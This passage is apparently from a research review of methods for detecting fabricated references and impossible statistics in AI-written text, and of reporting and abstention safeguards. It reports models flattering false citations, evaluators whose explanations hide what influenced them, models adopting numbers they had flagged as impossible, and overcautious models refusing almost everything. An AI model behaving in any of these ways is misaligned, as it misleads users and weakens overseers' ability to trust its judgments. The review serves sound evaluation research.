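The same detector's flags are much more reliable where fabrication is common. If 5% of the references were fabricated, about 83% of its flags would be right. It would therefore be more useful for checking a reading list that a chatbot wrote from memory than a typical published paper.

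İlter's new audit had this problem too. Its first pass flagged 49 references because no database listed them or because their identifier belonged to another work. Only five of the 49 were fabricated. The other eight fabrications had titles close enough to real ones to count as partial matches, so the first pass missed them. Comparing authors didn't help much, since a group of 67 references with familiar titles but different authors contained only four fabrications.

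A detector can reduce false accusations by discarding every doubtful case, as Topaz and colleagues did, but it misses more fabrications. It should also distinguish "not found" from "not checked", because a failed database query is no evidence of whether a reference exists. Asking several models, or one model several times, can help filter references without a database, but tends to discard obscure real works.

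### Whether the source backs the claim

To test whether a source backs a claim, automated tools usually have another model compare the claim with the source's text.

*Provenance Before Prose* (Fan, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes two mistakes by one such tool, FActScore, which splits a text into small claims and measures how many of them the evidence supports. An AI-written report on a drug study described an increase where the evidence showed a decrease, but it got a perfect score because its numbers appeared in the evidence. Another report correctly gave a rise from 2.77 to 5.76, but scored zero because it didn't say in words that the value had risen. These two cases were selected, so they don't show how often the tool fails. But they do show that this kind of check can miss a reversed result, which is about the worst mistake a report can make.

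### Evaluators swayed by references

A model that checks an answer may also be influenced by the answer's citations. *Justice or Prejudice?* (2024) tests this by adding a book citation, a website reference or a quotation from a famous person to an answer and checking whether the evaluator's verdict changes. According to *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026), appeals to authority raised scores in later experiments even when the prompt was written to counteract them.

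An evaluator's explanation may not reveal what influenced its judgment. In *The Judge Who Never Admits* (2026), models favoured answers attributed to an expert over those attributed to an ordinary person or a language model, but their written explanations almost never mentioned these labels.

False citations can also make a model abandon a correct answer. *Sycophants in the Courtroom* (2026) reports this for questions about EU law, and finds that larger models were more likely to rationalise the false authority. But models don't follow every misleading cue. *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (2026) cites one experiment in which evaluators often ignored a wrong reference answer, and another in which evaluators moved towards earlier scores even after being told to ignore them.

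Khurana, Ramana RN and Kumar (2026), in *Authority, Truth, and Citation Bias*, tested the effect of citations on a larger scale. They gave seven models true and false claims about general knowledge, science, law and medicine, with a real citation, a fabricated one or none. Adding a fabricated citation to a true claim raised the models' error rates by 3 to 22 percentage points. Real citations also raised the error rate on true claims for six of the seven models.

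They describe this as the effect of apparent authority, but some of the results look as if a citation made the model more likely to reject any claim, true or false. In Llama 3.1 8B, Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.4 mini, fabricated citations caused more errors on true claims and fewer on false ones.

The effect was largest for general knowledge, where the "real" citations came from the other three subjects. A citation to a medical paper is a good reason to doubt a claim about history. The journal's prestige made almost no difference.

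### Arithmetic checks

Arithmetic can show that some numbers are impossible, whatever their source. Suppose 20 people each answer a survey question with a whole number from 1 to 5, and a paper gives their average as 3.47. The answers must add up to a whole number. A total of 69 gives an average of 3.45 and 70 gives 3.50, so no total gives 3.47.

Psychologists call this the GRIM test, which Brown and Heathers published in 2017. It works best on small samples. With 20 answers, an average can end in only 20 of the 100 possible pairs of decimal digits, so an average with random decimals has an 80% chance of failing. With 50 answers the chance is 50%, and with 100 or more answers the test can't detect any errors at two decimal places.

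The test also works for percentages. If a survey of 40 kettle owners reports that 94% are satisfied, something is wrong, because 37 satisfied owners would be 92.5% and 38 would be 95%.

Another program, statcheck, recalculates p-values. A p-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the one observed if there were no real effect. It follows from the test result, so the two have to agree. For example, a z-score of 2.00 in a standard two-sided test gives a p-value of about 0.046, so a paper that reports 0.01 for that score contains an error. Alfaqeeh and colleagues write that statcheck examined about 250,000 p-values in psychology and found at least one inconsistency in about half of the papers.

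That result long predates chatbots, and it shows why a failed check doesn't prove fabrication. Authors mistype numbers and leave out details. If one of the 20 people skipped the question, the average of 3.47 is possible, because 66 divided by 19 rounds to 3.47.

Passing the check proves even less. *TAB-AUDIT* (2026) points out that these tools were not designed for papers whose tables come entirely from a language model. If a model invents 20 answers and calculates their average correctly, the average will pass.

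### Impossible statistics in a group chat

Language models can do this arithmetic, but Pradhan and Goley (2026) found in *Trust, but Don't Verify* that models often don't use it when they have several sources to weigh.

Six models read a workplace chat in which four sources estimated the share of customers that a company keeps. In one version, three sources said 45% to 48%. The fourth, an analyst, said 75%, based on 2,400 accounts, and gave a 95% confidence interval of either 72% to 78% or 74.97% to 75.03%.

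The second interval is impossible for a sample of that size:

standard error = √(0.75 × 0.25 ÷ 2,400) ≈ 0.0088

95% interval = 0.75 ± 1.96 × 0.0088, or about 73.3% to 76.7%

This interval is about 3.5 percentage points wide. The analyst's is 0.06 points wide, which is 58 times too narrow and would have required about eight million accounts. The first interval is wider than necessary but possible.

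Pradhan and Goley wrote similar chats about advertising and disease. The advertising analyst gave a p-value of 0.00003 for an experiment that divided 14 regions into two groups of seven. There are only 3,432 ways to do this, and the test compares the real division with all the others, so the p-value can't be lower than 1 in 3,432, or about 0.0003. In the disease chat, an epidemiologist reported a correlation of 0.97 between wastewater and clinical data. The highest published value is about 0.87, so 0.97 is implausible, though not strictly impossible.

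#### Shown alone

When the models reviewed the analyst's message by itself, they caught the impossible interval 95% to 100% of the time. They caught the correlation 75% to 97% of the time, except for GPT-5.4, which caught it 20% of the time. No model caught the p-value more than 23% of the time.

The prompt asked for statistical issues, and the models also reported some in every valid message they reviewed. The detection rates count only reviews that named the particular flaw, so the models could recognise the bad interval. But a user who counted any criticism as a warning could not have told the valid messages from the flawed ones.

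#### Weighed against other sources

To measure how much the analyst influenced each model, Pradhan and Goley used this formula:

influence = (model's estimate − average of other sources) ÷ (analyst's figure − average of other sources)

A score of 0 means the model followed the other sources, and 1 means it adopted the analyst's figure. If the others average 46% and the analyst says 75%, an estimate of 65% scores 19 ÷ 29, or about 0.66. Across the three subjects, Claude Opus 4.5 averaged 0.68 with valid statistics and 0.67 with impossible ones. GPT-5.4 showed the largest difference, averaging 0.58 with valid statistics and 0.48 with impossible ones.

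The analyst's description of the method produced most of the effect, even without statistics. Adding valid statistics increased the effect further, and adding impossible ones produced about 74% of that increase. For example, if adding valid statistics raised the score from 0.50 to 0.60, adding impossible ones instead would raise it to about 0.57.

The results behind this average differ by subject. In the customer chat, Opus 4.5, Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.4 gave the analyst almost the same share of the total influence with the impossible interval as with no statistics (60% and 60%, 44% and 44%, 46% and 45%). They still trusted the analyst too much for someone who had reported an impossible number, but the number itself added almost nothing to the analyst's influence. In the advertising chat, the models could rarely detect the flaw, so they were rarely ignoring a flaw they knew about.

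The disease chat is the best evidence for the paper's conclusion. Five of the six models usually recognised that the correlation was implausible when they saw it alone. In the chat, all six gave the epidemiologist more influence with the implausible correlation than with the valid one.

Pradhan and Goley also asked the models which source was most credible, without asking for an estimate. When the analyst cited impossible statistics, the models chose the analyst 76% to 100% of the time, compared with 7% to 36% when the analyst gave only a figure. The models were therefore not just moving towards a precise number. Calling one of the other sources a senior partner made almost no difference, so technical language influenced the models more than rank did.

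#### Noticing the problem and trusting the source anyway

Five of the models showed their written reasoning. They questioned the impossible interval in 12% to 29% of cases in the customer chat, and the statistic in at most 6% of cases in the other two chats. These rates are rough because another model classified the cases, and its label for questioning differed from a human's in 19 of 100 sampled cases.

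Even when they questioned the interval, the three Claude models still endorsed the analyst 48% to 77% of the time. In one case, Opus 4.5 described the interval as "extraordinarily narrow", then called the analyst's figure "the most methodologically rigorous" and adopted it. OLMo 3.1, an open model, suspected an error or manipulation of the data but also adopted the figure. Turning off written reasoning in the four models that allowed it made little difference to the overall pattern.

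Pradhan and Goley trained probes on OLMo 3.1 and Qwen3 32B to see whether the models' internal activity distinguished valid statistics from impossible ones. They trained each probe on one subject and tested it on another. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the probes averaged 0.87 for Qwen and 0.88 for OLMo when the message appeared alone. In the group chat, the averages fell to 0.52 and 0.56. Probes for whether the analyst's method suited the question still scored 0.83 and 0.92.

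The paper's abstract describes the signal for invalid numbers as "suppressed to chance", which is slightly overstated. A probe trained and tested on the customer chats alone scored 0.995 for OLMo, so the model's activity still reflected the impossible interval. Only the signal that worked across subjects disappeared. Even for messages shown alone, the probes trained on the disease chat often gave reversed answers in the other chats, and the scoring gave credit for consistent reversals. The models may therefore never have had a general signal for impossible statistics.

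#### Prompts that ask for scrutiny

Pradhan and Goley tried three additions to the prompt. The first, general advice to think critically, had no meaningful effect. The second told the models to verify that each source's statistics were consistent, and the third was a checklist of the exact kinds of flaw in the experiment. The table shows how the second and third additions changed the analyst's influence.

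| Model | Consistency prompt: impossible statistics | Consistency prompt: valid statistics | Checklist: impossible statistics | Checklist: valid statistics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | −0.24 | −0.05 | −0.39 | −0.18 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −0.15 | −0.17 | −0.45 | −0.30 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | −0.04 | −0.03 | −0.01 | +0.12 |
| Qwen3 32B | −0.04 | −0.04 | +0.12 | +0.24 |
| OLMo 3.1 | −0.19 | −0.16 | +0.05 | +0.10 |
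| GPT-5.4 | −0.19 | −0.15 | −0.22 | −0.04 |

They conclude that the prompts made models more suspicious in general rather than more discerning, because every model whose trust in impossible statistics clearly fell also trusted valid ones less. This describes Sonnet and OLMo well under the consistency prompt. It seems too harsh on Opus, whose trust in impossible statistics fell almost five times as much as its trust in valid ones. GPT-5.4 was similarly selective with the checklist. But writing the checklist requires knowing the likely flaws in advance, and it made two of the models trust impossible statistics more.

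Further training didn't solve the problem in OLMo, the only model family compared across successive versions. OLMo became better at discounting unsuitable methods (from 0.44 to 0.61 on the influence scale) but barely better at discounting impossible numbers (from 0.02 to 0.06). Published statistics are almost always consistent, so models may have gained little in training from checking them. None of the six models is among the leading ones of late 2026.

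### Binding each number to a record

A spreadsheet or database can supply a number directly, so nobody has to rely on a model to copy it correctly. Alfaqeeh and colleagues built a checker that looks for a number's origin after an agent has written its paper. Solatorio, at the World Bank, designed Proof-Carrying Numbers, which records the origin while the model writes.

1. The database sends the model each value with an identifier.
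2. The model writes the number inside a tag that contains the identifier.
3. A separate program looks up the record and compares the two values.
4. The program displays a mark next to the number if they match and a warning if they don't.

The developer chooses the rule for the comparison, which may require an exact match, allow rounding, or accept a value within a set range if the model writes a word such as "about". The model can't add the mark by typing a tick, because the separate program controls the display. Any number without a tag gets no mark.

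In Solatorio's example, a user asks for the Philippines' economic growth in 2024. The database gives 5.69201612823412%, and the model writes 5.69%. The developer required an exact match, so the user sees a warning beside a good answer. If this happens often, users may learn to ignore the warnings. A rule that allows rounding to the nearest whole number has the opposite problem, because it also accepts "6%".

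Solatorio proves that a marked number always matches the record its tag points to, but the system checks only the value, not the sentence around it. If a model wrote that Indonesia's economy grew by 5.69% and attached the tag for the Philippines, the number could still be marked. Misattributed numbers like this seem to be common in papers by research agents. The system also can't yet verify figures calculated from several records, such as "18% faster". The paper doesn't report how often models use the tags correctly or whether the marks help readers.

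### Fixing the claims before writing

In the same paper as the FActScore examples, Fan and colleagues propose *claim-locked reporting*, which leaves fewer decisions to the model. A program turns finished statistical results into a list of claims, each with a source, its numbers, the direction of the effect and a limit on how strongly the report may state it. Another program prints the numbers, and the model writes only the text that connects them.

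One example compares brain scans of people with obesity and people of normal weight. The groups differed in 10,041 connections between brain regions, but only eight differences remained after adjusting for body mass index. A model could report the first number accurately and still mislead readers. Claim-locked reporting requires the two numbers to be reported together and forbids phrases such as "independent obesity effect".

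Fan and colleagues compared this with several other methods. The closest was a template in which a model chose which results to include and a program printed them.

| Measure | Model writes freely | Template | Claim-locked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same numbers in repeated brain-scan reports | 32.3% | 61.1% | 98.5% |
| Same numbers in repeated clinical-trial reports | 74.7% | 79.5% | 100% |
| Clinical-trial reports with an unsupported statistical result | 5.9% | 2.5% | 0% |
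| Direction of the effect reversed, where the report gave a clear direction | 12.0% | 14.3% | 0% |

The template reversed directions about as often as free writing did, so printing numbers accurately wasn't enough. Having a second model correct the report didn't make the numbers more stable, and in the brain-scan reports it gave the least repeatable numbers, at 15.2%.

Some of the perfect scores are close to automatic, because the program had little chance to reverse a trial's result when it received the correct direction in advance and printed it. The reversal rates come from 120 reports per method and leave out trials that found no significant difference, whose results are easy to overstate. If the original analysis is wrong, the report will also be wrong, even if its numbers are repeatable.

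Automatic flags can also be misleading. A program that looked for unmatched numbers raised 181 flags for claim-locked reports and 89 for the template, which would make the claim-locked method look twice as bad. But when the researchers inspected the flags, they found that all 181 were harmless, while 20 of the template's 89 were unsupported results.

Claim-locked reporting needs a structured set of results and rules for each field. It can suit a laboratory that produces many similar reports, but a chatbot that recommends kettles usually has no such data.

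### Training models to abstain

If no data are available, the model can decline to give a figure or a source. Developers can encourage this by changing how they score answers during training. Kalai and colleagues propose keeping one point for a correct answer and none for "I don't know", but deducting points for wrong answers, so that wild guesses no longer raise the expected score. The question would state the penalty.

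If a model should answer only when its chance of being right is above some threshold *t*, the penalty should be:

penalty for a wrong answer = t ÷ (1 − t)

With a threshold of 75%, a wrong answer loses three points. A model with a 60% chance of being right would average 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 points by answering, so it does better by abstaining.

The cost is that the model also withholds answers that would have been right. Suppose it faces 100 questions and has a 95% chance of answering 40 of them correctly, a 60% chance for another 40, and a 20% chance for the last 20. If it judges these chances accurately, the expected results are:

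| Rule | Right | Wrong | Unanswered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always answer | 66 | 34 | 0 |
| Answer above 50% (penalty of 1) | 62 | 18 | 20 |
| Answer above 75% (penalty of 3) | 38 | 2 | 60 |

The first threshold is worthwhile because it avoids 16 errors and loses only four correct answers. Raising it to 75% avoids another 16 errors but loses 24 correct answers. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how serious a mistake would be. A lawyer preparing a court filing would probably prefer the stricter rule, while someone looking for ideas to check later might not.

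Models get references to famous papers right much more often than references to obscure ones, so the requests a cautious model declined would also mostly be about obscure subjects. Users often need the most help with these requests.

The rule works only if the model can judge its chances of success. With a 50% threshold, ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra would still have attempted every geometry conjecture it chose, although it settled few of them. Making a model more cautious without improving its judgment can lead it to refuse almost everything, as Ferrando and colleagues found when they strengthened the "unknown" feature in Gemma 2 2B.

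A model that lacks evidence for a judgment can sometimes still give it. It could recommend the Brenholt K2 and say that it has no test results or survey to support the choice. The user would still get a recommendation, and would know that it rests only on the model's judgment. Training could reward this by scoring the judgment and its support separately, with no penalty for a missing citation and a large one for an invented citation.
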